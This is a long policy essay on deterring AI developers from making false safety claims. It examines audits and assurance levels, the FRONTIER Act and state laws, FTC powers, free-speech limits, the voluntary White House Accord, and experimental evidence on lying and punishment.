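Organisation charts are easy to provide and reveal few secrets, but a reviewer who sees nothing else can't tell whether staff follow the developer's procedures. Logs and interviews provide better evidence but create more security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to work on its premises and recording which files they open.

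Finally, the reviewer tests a random selection of controls and reports any departures from the framework. Few firms have all the skills this takes. The big accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews but know little about advanced AI, while specialist evaluators such as METR understand advanced AI but know little about running compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing them.

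A review can wrongly pass a developer if staff keep quiet because they fear retaliation or want the launch to go ahead, or if the reviewer is lenient in the hope of keeping a large client. Sampling can also miss failures. Suppose a framework translates into 100 controls and the reviewer tests 20 at random. If the developer has neglected five controls, the reviewer has a 68% chance of finding at least one of them, but if it has neglected only one, the chance is 20%. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing general sloppiness than a single concealed failure. At a 20% chance of detection, exposure would have to cost the developer $1 billion to deter the $200 million lie in the earlier examples.

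A reviewer can also wrongly fail a company, for instance if they misread a commitment or if staff did the work without documenting it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI itself called its framework ambiguous, so a reviewer could have reported that it was impossible to tell whether the company had complied. That would have been fair to OpenAI, but the public would have learned nothing more about the model. Homewood and colleagues recommend that reviewers identify ambiguous wording so that the developer can fix it. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies should have a chance to correct factual errors in an audit, provided they can't influence its conclusions.

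### How much an audit can rule out

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit could have missed.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
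| 2. Moderate | Months; samples of test logs, staff interviews, and the model with its safeguards removed | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; hidden models | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to every model and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
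| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends limited assurance for all frontier AI and, as a near-term goal, moderate assurance for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 only limited assurance was available. The proposal forecast that moderate assurance would be ready by mid-2026 and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon.

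The recommended levels would therefore catch many careless or selective disclosures, but not a company determined to deceive its auditor. Auditors providing moderate assurance could still settle some disputes that outsiders can't, because they confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. They could have established which model Google's Deep Think was running on, or whether Meta submitted a special version to a benchmark.

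Access is a bigger obstacle to deeper audits than money. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.025% of a developer's $20 billion turnover. The Illinois text entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, but it doesn't mention staff or computer systems, so an auditor might be unable to insist on interviews or tests. The FRONTIER Act names both staff and systems. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. A developer with bad news would then have less reason to withhold it.

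### One false claim under two systems

Suppose the $20 billion developer hires ten experts to attack its safeguard against biological weapons, and two get past it. The developer leaves out their results and states in its system card that every attack failed. This false statement brings in $200 million of extra profit.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed verifier could ask for the full test records and compare them with the system card. Unless staff had hidden or destroyed the two results, the verifier would find the lie and report it to the Commerce Department. The verifier's stated power to refer cases covers breaches of the verification rules, and false statements in a system card break a separate part of the bill. The US attorney general could still read the unredacted report and sue, and a court would then decide whether the developer knowingly misstated the results.

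The fine could be up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts separately. If the verifier exposed the lie after 180 days, the developer corrected the card at once, and the court counted every day, the maximum would be $180 million, which is $20 million less than the developer gained. If the developer left the claim uncorrected for another year, the maximum would rise to $545 million. The daily fine therefore gives a developer good reason to correct a lie once a verifier has found it, but not enough reason to avoid telling it. The developer must also publish a summary of the verifier's findings, which could drive away enough customers to wipe out the remaining gain.

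The bill's ban on false statements also covers only these mandatory reports, so making the same false statement in a blog post would not violate it. The California, New York and Illinois laws might have covered the post, but Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would replace them with federal rules. General consumer protection law would still apply to the post.

Hassabis's standards body would test the model without relying on the developer's account. If its experts got past the safeguard, the body would fail the model. The developer could still release it under the voluntary scheme, but under the mandatory one it would have to fix the safeguard first and would lose sales in the meantime.

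But the developer would have faced the same delay if it had admitted the weakness, so lying would bring no extra penalty. Even if the body caught 90% of faulty safeguards, a developer that lied would keep its $200 million one time in ten, which is worth $20 million on average. The body would protect the public from most faulty safeguards without making developers more truthful about them. To make them more truthful, it would need to compare their claims with its own results and penalise them for the differences, as a body with FINRA's power to fine could.

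### Legitimacy and compulsion

Critics object that a private body can't search an office or compel anyone to testify, and that nobody elected it. The FRONTIER Act makes the second problem worse by having verifiers decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That is a political question about how much danger people should accept in return for new medicines or faster economic growth, and a private firm has no special authority to answer it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, and identifies this as his main disagreement with Hassabis.

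Supporters reply that the private body can establish the facts and pass them to officials who answer to voters and have the power to punish. Checking whether two attackers got past a safeguard requires no political mandate. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a nonprofit to oversee the auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper says very high assurance would probably need direct government involvement, partly for legitimacy and partly because some of the evidence would be secret.

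A law can also force developers to cooperate with private checkers, who can't compel them on their own. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing a verifier access. After 200 days, the maximum fine would reach $200 million, equal to the gain from the lie.

The effect of a verifier's findings then depends on how large a penalty the public enforcer can impose. Suppose officials working alone would catch 5% of liars, a verifier's findings raise that to 50%, and nobody punishes honest developers by mistake. With a $600 million fine, the average amount a liar would pay rises from $30 million to $300 million, which is enough to deter a lie worth $200 million. With a $1 million fine, it rises only from $50,000 to $500,000.

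The enforcer also has to receive the evidence and be willing to use it. The Illinois text entitles the state attorney general only to a redacted copy of the audit. The FRONTIER Act gives federal officials a verifier's full report, and lets state attorneys general sue if the federal government does not.

Verifiers' recommendations would have less force than their findings of fact. A developer would have to answer the recommendations in writing, but the bill sets no penalty for declining to carry them out. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government press companies to fix weaknesses earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

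## The case against new powers to punish

Opponents of new penalties argue that the law already punishes lies about safety, that officials often couldn't tell whether a safety claim was false, and that a government could use the penalties against companies it dislikes. Few of them think developers should be free to lie about safety. Some would rely on voluntary commitments instead of penalties, such as the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

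### Existing law and reputation

The Federal Trade Commission has already used its general power over deceptive claims against several AI companies, without needing a special law on AI. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), list cases over the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-generated content, a chatbot that could supposedly replace a lawyer, and AI systems for recognising faces and finding weapons.

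The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that often warns against excessive regulation, agrees that the FTC can act against false factual claims in AI marketing. It adds that competition punishes bad products too. When Google's chatbot produced ideologically charged falsehoods, public criticism led the company to revise it quickly.

If these pressures are strong enough, a new fine adds little deterrence. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of exposure deters the $200 million lie if exposure costs $1 billion. If damages and lost business already cost that much, California's $1 million fine would add only $200,000 to the expected loss. Honest developers would also pay lawyers to vet every disclosure, and some might publish less.

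Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, offers Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of companies policing themselves. Anthropic's own tests showed that the model could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Although no law required it to, the company announced in April that it would not release Mythos to the public for now, and gave a small group of companies access so they could improve their defences. Lyons argues that developers know their models best and have commercial reasons to be careful, and that lawsuits over real injuries gradually reveal which practices are dangerous.

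Lyons also warns that regulation can protect large companies from competition, because start-ups find compliance harder to afford. But he is writing about government approval before release, which every developer would have to pay for. A penalty for false statements costs an honest developer much less, as long as officials rarely make mistakes.

Supporters of enforcement can reply that the Mythos example shows only what a company did with a result it was willing to publish. A company that says its model is too powerful to release is also advertising the model's power, which isn't true of a company that admits a safeguard has failed. The Google example has a similar weakness, because users saw the chatbot's false answers for themselves but can't see a test result that a developer has left out.

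The calculation above also assumes that exposure would cost $1 billion. If it cost $400 million, the expected loss would be $80 million and the lie would be profitable. Existing law and reputation may therefore deter a lie that is easy to prove and would outrage customers, but do much less to deter one that customers would never notice.

### When nobody knows whether a claim is false

Lyons borrows a distinction between risk, where people can estimate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. Trials can measure a drug's dangers because its chemistry is fixed. But a language model can receive a nearly infinite range of inputs, and even developers with full access to their models can't predict or eliminate every failure. He concludes that a government certificate of safety would give false reassurance.

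An official who ruled that a developer's safety claim was false would need to know something that the developer's own scientists may not know. Two competent experts could read the same test results and disagree about whether the model was dangerous. If officials fined developers whenever they disagreed with them, they would often punish honest mistakes, and careful developers would learn to stop making safety claims.

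Even an accurate test score can mean little. Public Knowledge and its partners cite a review of AI benchmarks that found weaknesses in nearly every paper it examined. Researchers often failed to define what they were trying to measure and rarely used statistical tests. The three groups think benchmarks are not yet good enough for a law to require developers to publish their scores.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues that the FTC's traditional cases concerned specific claims, such as that a product prevents disease or that a service has no hidden fees. It contrasts these with OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable," a vague aspiration that no trial could confirm or refute.

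But this argument, like the objection that regulators lack expertise, is stronger for some claims than for others. The table shows how much scientific judgment each requires.

| Claim | What an investigator would have to establish | Scientific judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| "All ten attacks on the safeguard failed" | What the test logs show | Little |
| "We tested for biological risks before release" | Whether the test took place, and when | Little |
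| "The model scored 90% on this benchmark" | Whether the released version scored 90% under the stated conditions | Some |
| "The model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" | Whether the evidence justifies the claim | A great deal |
| "We care deeply about safety" | Nothing definite enough to check | Not applicable |

Even for the claim about biological weapons, the official does not have to decide whether the model is safe. The FTC already requires companies to have enough evidence for what they claim about their products, so an investigator could ask whether the developer had tests that justified such a confident statement. If the science is too uncertain for an official to call the claim false, it is probably too uncertain for the developer to make it without qualification.

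Public Knowledge and its partners suggest that benchmark scores could serve as evidence for claims that developers already choose to make, even if no law should require the scores. Some cases would still be hard, because experts disagree about how much evidence is enough. California's good-faith exception would protect developers in many of these cases.

### Who decides what is accurate

The FTC gave opponents an example of how officials might stretch a power to police deception. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, after an executive order required its chairman to issue one. The FTC reasons that AI companies lead customers to expect the best output possible, so a company that steers its model towards other objectives has probably deceived them unless it prominently discloses this. The objectives that worry the FTC include correcting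 "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'".

This proposal concerns a model's outputs, whereas a safety disclosure is a company's own statement about its model. An official must decide what the model should have answered, perhaps about immigration or gender, before punishing a distorted output. If a company is accused of falsely claiming that ten attacks failed, the official only has to find out how many succeeded.

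Cato, ICLE and the digital rights groups objected to the proposal on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment limits the US government's power over speech, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as protected expression. The objectors argue that developers make similar editorial choices when they train a model. Cato asks whether the FTC could have acted against Fox News for its old motto, "Fair & Balanced". The digital rights groups warn that a future commission could apply the same power to model outputs about climate science or vaccines.

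These objections are an argument for keeping the power to punish narrow, since none of the objectors defends false advertising. ICLE says the FTC may bring careful cases over misleading marketing, because advertising receives less constitutional protection than other speech. The digital rights groups say ordinary deception law may apply if a company promises one thing and secretly designs its product to do another.

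Free-speech law limits even a narrow power to punish false statements. ICLE notes that the government must prove more than falsity to win a fraud case. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished people for falsely claiming military honours, and refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected. A developer might argue that an executive's essay about catastrophic risk contributes to public debate and is not advertising. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could therefore be easier to defend when the statement promotes a product.

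The Constitution also limits what a government can make companies disclose. Courts have generally allowed governments to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in a commercial setting. The digital rights groups think a law could probably require a model card (a short standard description of a model) or the publication of a model's system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives it). They think forcing a company to confess to an ideology would be unconstitutional, but acknowledge that the law on such disclosures is unsettled.

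### Power used for other ends

Opponents can also point to what the government did to Anthropic. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", according to *From oversight to coercion*, an opinion piece by Gregory, a philosopher who studies the rule of law. The Washington Examiner reports in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* that several lawsuits between the two sides followed.

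Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that within two months, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models. The administration was also considering a formal government role in vetting all new models. An opponent could reasonably conclude that the risk label had more to do with a contract dispute than with any fixed judgment about security.

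The digital rights groups contrast this with the treatment of xAI, whose chatbot Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. They argue that if any company had steered its model in ways users did not expect, it was xAI. Yet the FTC took no action against the company, and the Defense Department awarded it a $200 million contract soon after another Grok scandal. Although the groups chose the comparison to support their case, it gives a fair reason to doubt that this administration would enforce an accuracy rule evenly.

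An investigation is expensive even for a company that is cleared, so officials can change a company's behaviour by threatening to investigate. Gregory concludes more broadly that wider authority over AI companies doesn't necessarily protect citizens, because an authoritarian government can use safety rules to make companies obey it.

But the government did not accuse Anthropic of a false safety claim. It used powers it held as a customer and as the authority on military suppliers, which it would have had with or without a law on safety disclosures. The episode is good evidence that officials will use power over AI companies for their own purposes, but weaker evidence that refusing them this particular power would protect companies from pressure.

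A law could make the power to punish harder to abuse by covering only specific factual claims, requiring the government to prove its case in court, and letting several authorities enforce it. A state attorney general could then pursue a developer that the federal government was protecting, but could also pursue one that the state's own politicians disliked. Public findings from an independent auditor would make a baseless accusation easier to recognise. However, a law limited to provable facts would miss many misleading statements.

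### The White House Accord

Voluntary commitments promise better safety practices without giving officials a new weapon. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

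- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that stop models hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

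Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", according to MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

Speed is one of the accord's advantages. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028.

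Critics object that the companies have made very few enforceable promises. The White House accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. An auditor could therefore tell the board that a system card was false, and the public might never find out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement has no single testing method or common government-appointed auditor. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted by MercoPress, said that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

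Existing law would give the accord some force. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC or a state could pursue it for making a false statement of fact. But a company that openly abandoned the commitment would probably face only criticism. The earlier White House commitments give little reassurance, since Wang and colleagues often found too little public evidence to tell whether companies had kept them.

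Another voluntary scheme is even less visible to outsiders. In June, Trump signed an order under which developers can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government must be able to block dangerous models. In August the White House said it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models, Fortune (2026) reported, and without it customers can't judge what a model has passed.

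### A model of the accord, and a condition for promises to work

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks whether the accord would slow the race between developers. Gan models three laboratories, each choosing how much computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three stand to gain, but arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

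In the main version of the model, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a laboratory: 0.25% because it gets its reward sooner and 2.5% because its chance of the prize improves. Each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates. It will therefore slow down only if a month's delay cuts the total danger by more than

3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

The percentages measure cumulative hazard, which is not quite the same as the probability of a catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, none could gain the prize by speeding up and the pace would reflect the whole danger, so a cut of 0.25% would be enough. The laboratories would then take 69 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 18 months when they race.

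The accord changes none of the numbers in that formula, so in the model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety work. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by racing faster. With the same 25% share and a common limit on speed, the chance is 4%.

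These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusts the value of the contest so that the laboratories race at an assumed speed. The model doesn't measure how well audits work or whether companies tell the truth about safety. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would leave the race just as fast, so the result is not an argument for fining companies that lie. But it does suggest that a developer under the accord would still have a strong commercial reason to play down any test result that might delay a launch.

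Promises can work better if developers are punished for breaking them. The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues argued this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), using an evolutionary game, in which players copy the strategies that earn more. They found that punishing every developer that takes risks can do harm, because it suppresses some risky development that benefits society. Letting developers choose whether to join a safety agreement, and punishing only those that joined and then broke it, avoided this over-regulation and still produced good outcomes in the model.

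Han and colleagues support letting developers choose their own commitments, on the condition that either the other developers or an institution punishes those that break them. The White House Accord has no such punishment. Applied to safety disclosures, their approach would resemble a law that let developers write their own frameworks and penalised them for violating those frameworks.

### Whom the public would trust

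Surveys offer some support for public authority over self-regulation, but less than campaigners might hope. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of proposals at random to estimate how much each feature affects people's choices, respondents compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal would strengthen either safety or innovation, at the national or international level, and named either "government authorities" or "technology firms" as the "actors developing" it.

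People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but they preferred government to companies by only about 3 points. This preference for government appeared in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference and Brazilians slightly preferred companies. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference between government and companies.

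Participants in the experiment said who should develop the rules, not who should punish those who break them. They also had no option to choose an independent body. A participant who wanted companies to write technical standards and courts to punish lies could consistently have chosen "technology firms".

From 18 to 29 June, during a dispute between Anthropic and the government over the safety of a new model, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). Asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. Asked who should have final authority in a dispute over AI safety, 49% chose the government and 15% chose AI companies.

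In the same poll, 89% agreed that companies should have to submit their most powerful models to independent review, and just as many said companies should have to publish safety test results. Support was almost equal among Democrats and Republicans. People tend to agree with proposals that sound protective, so these figures probably overstate how many would accept the drawbacks. The question about trust also named a single company in a public dispute, and Republicans were much more likely than other respondents to side with the government. None of the reported questions covered who should punish a developer for a false claim.

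## Whether people lie less when they can be punished: the experiments

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly compares users, a regulator and an independent body as punishers of false safety reports. In such an experiment, participants playing developers would learn the result of a safety test and report it, and each candidate would in turn have the power to punish false reports. The closest work is a computer simulation, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), in which a regulator oversees a market of AI companies. Each month the regulator picks one of seven options, including requiring safety reports, ordering an audit and imposing a fine. Fixed rules make the choice in some runs and a language model in others. A simulation can't show how people respond to a threat of punishment, so the best evidence comes from experiments on lying and cooperation in general.

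Most of the experiments on lying use a sender-receiver game. The sender knows something the receiver does not, and sends a message about it that may be true or false. The receiver decides whether to act on the message. A developer with private test results is like the sender, and a customer who has to rely on the developer's system card is like the receiver.

### When punishing a liar is expensive

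In Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2004), *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game*, receivers could wipe out a sender's earnings for the round, but only by giving up their own. Receivers trusted more messages when they had this power, but senders did not tell the truth significantly more often. The players who gave up their earnings to punish liars were also unusually honest as senders, while those who let lies pass behaved much as economists expect of people who care only about money.

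Their follow-up, *Enjoy the Silence* (2007), let senders pay to stay silent, and again punishment did not reduce lying. Developers can usually stay silent for free and may even profit from it, so we can learn little from this experiment about whether penalties would make them stop publishing.

Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl (2011), in *Truth, trust, and sanctions*, ran a longer version with 160 students at Maastricht University. In each round a computer picked A or B and showed the choice only to the sender, who told the receiver, truthfully or not, which it was. The receiver then guessed A or B. A correct guess earned the receiver five points and the sender one, while a wrong guess reversed the payments. Each point was worth 5 euro cents. In some pairs, the receiver could then learn the truth and cut both players' earnings to zero. A receiver who had believed a lie had to give up 5 cents to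 take 25 from the liar.

For the first 60 rounds, the researchers randomly assigned players to pairs with or without punishment. Senders told the truth 54% of the time without punishment and 58% with it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Trust rose much more, with receivers trusting 56% of messages without punishment and 73% with it.

This extra trust helps explain why punishment achieved so little. Receivers punished 47% of the lies they had believed, but lies also succeeded more often because receivers believed more messages. At these average rates, a lie earned the sender about 2.2 points and the truth about 1.9. If receivers had kept trusting only 56% of messages, the truth would have earned more than a lie, at about 2.4 points compared with 1.9.

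Receivers also believed a lie in about 31% of rounds with punishment, compared with 26% without it, although they disbelieved fewer true messages. A weak penalty for false safety claims could similarly make the public more trusting without making developers much more truthful.

Peeters and colleagues classed 53 of the 160 players as "sanctioners" because they usually paid to punish lies they had believed. Sanctioners told the truth 64% of the time when nobody could punish them and 73% when somebody could. The other players told the truth about half the time in both cases. The threat of punishment therefore worked mainly on players who were already more honest than the rest.

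In the last 40 rounds, players chose whether to play with punishment before they knew which role they would have. They chose it only 30% of the time. Sanctioners chose it in about half of their decisions, and other players in a fifth. When the other players chose it, they told the truth in only 42% of their messages, perhaps because receivers in rounds with punishment trusted 86% of messages.

These choices suggest that most developers may stay out of voluntary schemes, such as the safety agreement that Han and colleagues modelled, and that some may join to exploit the trust that membership brings. But real developers have one reason to join that these players lacked, since customers may prefer a company that has accepted penalties.

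### When punishing a liar is free

Punishment had a much larger effect when receivers did not have to pay for it. *Punishing liars* (Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego, 2018) studied 388 students at a Spanish university, each of whom played once. Senders saw what several options would pay each player, then claimed that one of them would earn the receiver the most. Receivers saw no payments and could only accept or reject the advice. A sender whose honest advice was accepted earned €5. A successful lie earned the sender €6 or €15 and cost the receiver €1 or €10, depending on the scenario.

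Receivers who accepted false advice and found out could cut the sender's earnings to €2 at no cost to themselves. The researchers varied the chance of finding out from 100% down to 10%. In a comparison group, receivers always found out but could not punish the sender, so any difference between the groups came from the punishment, not the embarrassment of exposure.

The table shows the percentage of senders who gave honest advice. The figures for the three lower detection rates are calculated from the study's regression results.

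| Chance of finding out | Lie gains €1, costs receiver €1 | Lie gains €1, costs receiver €10 | Lie gains €10, costs receiver €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no punishment | 31% | 38% | 14% |
| 100%, with punishment | 87% | 80% | 70% |
| 50%, with punishment | 88% | 78% | 66% |
| 25%, with punishment | 57% | 40% | 23% |
| 10%, with punishment | 77% | 67% | 27% |

When receivers were certain to find out about a lie, the threat of punishment more than doubled honesty in every scenario. Behnk and colleagues conclude that an authority could cut monitoring considerably without losing much honesty, if punishment is severe and costs the punisher nothing. Their results support this when lying gains little, but when a lie gained €10, honesty fell from 70% to 27% as the chance of detection dropped from 100% to 10%. A developer deciding whether to hide a failed test before a launch has a lot to gain,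 so the last column is more relevant.

Senders were still more honest than the deterrence condition predicts. If receivers accepted every message and punished every lie they discovered, a lie worth €1 would be profitable whenever the chance of detection was below 25%, and a lie worth €10 whenever it was below 77%. Yet most senders told the truth when a lie was worth €1 and the chance of detection was 10%, and two thirds did when a lie was worth €10 and the chance was 50%. Receivers actually punished only 7 of the 15 liars they could have punished, even though punishing was free.

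The researchers suggest that senders dreaded being punished as well as losing money. They reached this explanation mostly by ruling out others, such as that senders expected receivers to punish more often when detection was rare. They also mention that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Either tendency would make a small chance of punishment deter lying more than its expected cost alone would.

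The dip at 25% is hard to explain and may be partly due to chance. Each group with punishment had only about 30 senders, so the difference between 57% and 77% in the first column amounts to six people. A study would need roughly 150 senders in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in honesty from 75% to 60%. The small groups also weaken the claim that honesty did not fall at low detection rates, because 30 senders are too few to rule out a moderate fall.

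Another weakness is that the comparison group's data came from an earlier experiment by the same researchers, so students were not assigned at random to play with or without punishment. *Punishment and disclosure probabilities in an experimental deception game*, an earlier manuscript, includes a second comparison group, also from the earlier experiment, in which receivers found out half the time and could not punish. Punishment made senders much more honest in that comparison too, which offers some reassurance.

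As in Maastricht, receivers responded more to the existence of a penalty than to how well it worked. Without punishment, they accepted 33% of messages. With punishment and certain detection, they accepted 70%. They still accepted 70% when the chance of detection fell to 25%, although only about 40% of the messages were honest. Customers might likewise be reassured by a law against false safety claims without asking how often anyone enforces it.

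### What the successful experiments had in common

Behnk and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments to work out why punishment so often fails to stop lying. In one, by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang in 2009, receivers could pay a little to take a modest amount from a dishonest adviser. This reduced the bias in the advice only if receivers knew from the start that the adviser had a conflict of interest. In another, by Erik Kimbrough and Jared Rubin in 2013, players could take someone who had deceived them to a jury of other players, and deception fell at once. *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (Xiao, 2013) instead let a third player halve the sender's earnings for free.

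| Experiment | Cost to the punisher | Loss to the liar | Did lying fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz | All earnings from the round | All earnings from the round | No |
| Peeters and colleagues | All earnings from the round | All earnings from the round | Not significantly |
| Church and Kuang | 10 points out of 100 to 200 | 25 points out of 100 to 140 | Only if receivers knew about the conflict of interest |
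| Kimbrough and Rubin | A fifth of the starting money, if the jury refused | The amount owed plus that fifth | Yes |
| Xiao | Nothing | Half of earnings | Yes, unless the punisher profited or receivers did not know about the punishment |
| Behnk and colleagues | Nothing | All but €2 | Yes |

Behnk and colleagues conclude that punishment reduces lying when it hurts the liar and costs the punisher little. That makes sense, because people who have to pay to punish often won't, and liars can expect this. But no experiment in the table changed only the cost of punishing. The failures are also less independent than they look, because Marc Vorsatz co-wrote both of the studies at the top of the table and *Enjoy the Silence*, and all three used nearly the same game. Players swapped roles over at least 50 rounds, and both sides knew that the sender gained by misleading the receiver. Any of those features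 could have contributed to the result.

If the cost to the punisher is what matters, that is a reason not to rely on individual users, who would usually lose money by suing alone. Behnk and colleagues compare their free punishment to a legal system in which the loser pays the winner's costs. Many state consumer laws allow this to some extent. A regulator's officials are closer still to the receivers who could punish for free, because they don't personally pay for their investigations, although their agency's budget limits how many cases they can bring.

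Church and Kuang's result suggests that a penalty may work better when customers know what a developer stands to gain from a favourable claim. For example, a system card could state whether a failed test would have delayed the launch. This would be easy to do, but nobody has tested whether it makes developers more truthful.

Detecting lies may depend on informants. In a 2013 experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Matthew Stephenson, players could report liars to a central authority, and enough did so that lying was eventually no longer profitable. But when groups could choose their own members, they often avoided people who had reported others, and the system stopped working. A law that protects employees from retaliation by their current company does little to stop other companies from later refusing to hire them.

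### Making a false statement an explicit lie

Many people avoid lying even when nobody can catch them. In one common experiment, people roll a die in private and earn money according to the number they report. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) cites an analysis of ninety papers on such experiments, with about 40,000 participants in 47 countries. The analysis found that people give up about three quarters of what they could gain by lying. If this reluctance depends on how obvious the lie is, a regulator might be able to strengthen it just by changing the wording of a form.

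Brown and colleagues tested the effect of wording with 159 participants at Texas A&M University in 2021. In each round, two players were workers and a third was a staffer who made no decisions. Each worker knew privately whether they were a beginner or an expert, and made a report that affected everyone's pay. The staffer earned $5 if both reports were correct, $3 if one was, and $1 if neither was.

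In one experiment, nobody could punish workers for what they typed. To choose the expert's option, some had to type "I am an expert", while others typed a neutral label, such as "Option B", that had the same consequences. Beginners chose this option 80% of the time with the neutral label, but only 35% when they had to type the false sentence.

In a second version, workers could also decline to answer. Explicit labels reduced the share of beginners who chose the expert's option from 68% to 40%. Few beginners declined to answer (5% with neutral labels and 9% with explicit ones), but declining brought them no particular advantage. A developer has a much better reason to stay silent if silence hides a bad result.

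These results offer some support for signed attestations, in which a named person confirms that particular facts are true. Much of a safety framework is worded so loosely that an executive could approve a misleading account without feeling that they had lied. That would be harder if they had to sign a specific false statement, such as "all ten attacks on the safeguard failed, and we have left out no results". An investigator could also check such a statement more easily against the test logs.

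But the lies in this experiment were unusually easy to give up. In the version with two options, a beginner who lied earned no more than one who told the truth. The lie gave the other worker an extra $2 and took $2 from the staffer, so workers gained only if they lied for each other. The prospect of typing a false sentence outweighed that gain, but it might not outweigh a promotion or shares worth millions of dollars. The experiment also tested typed sentences, not signatures.

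Companies also choose who signs. Four of the 24 workers who used explicit wording in the two-option version still claimed to be experts in all ten rounds that counted, compared with 16 of the 24 who used neutral labels. Some people therefore seem willing to lie whatever the wording, and a company could have one of them sign the form. It could also choose an executive who has never seen the test results and can sign in good faith. Requiring a signature from the person who ran the tests would make both tactics harder.

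### Who does the punishing

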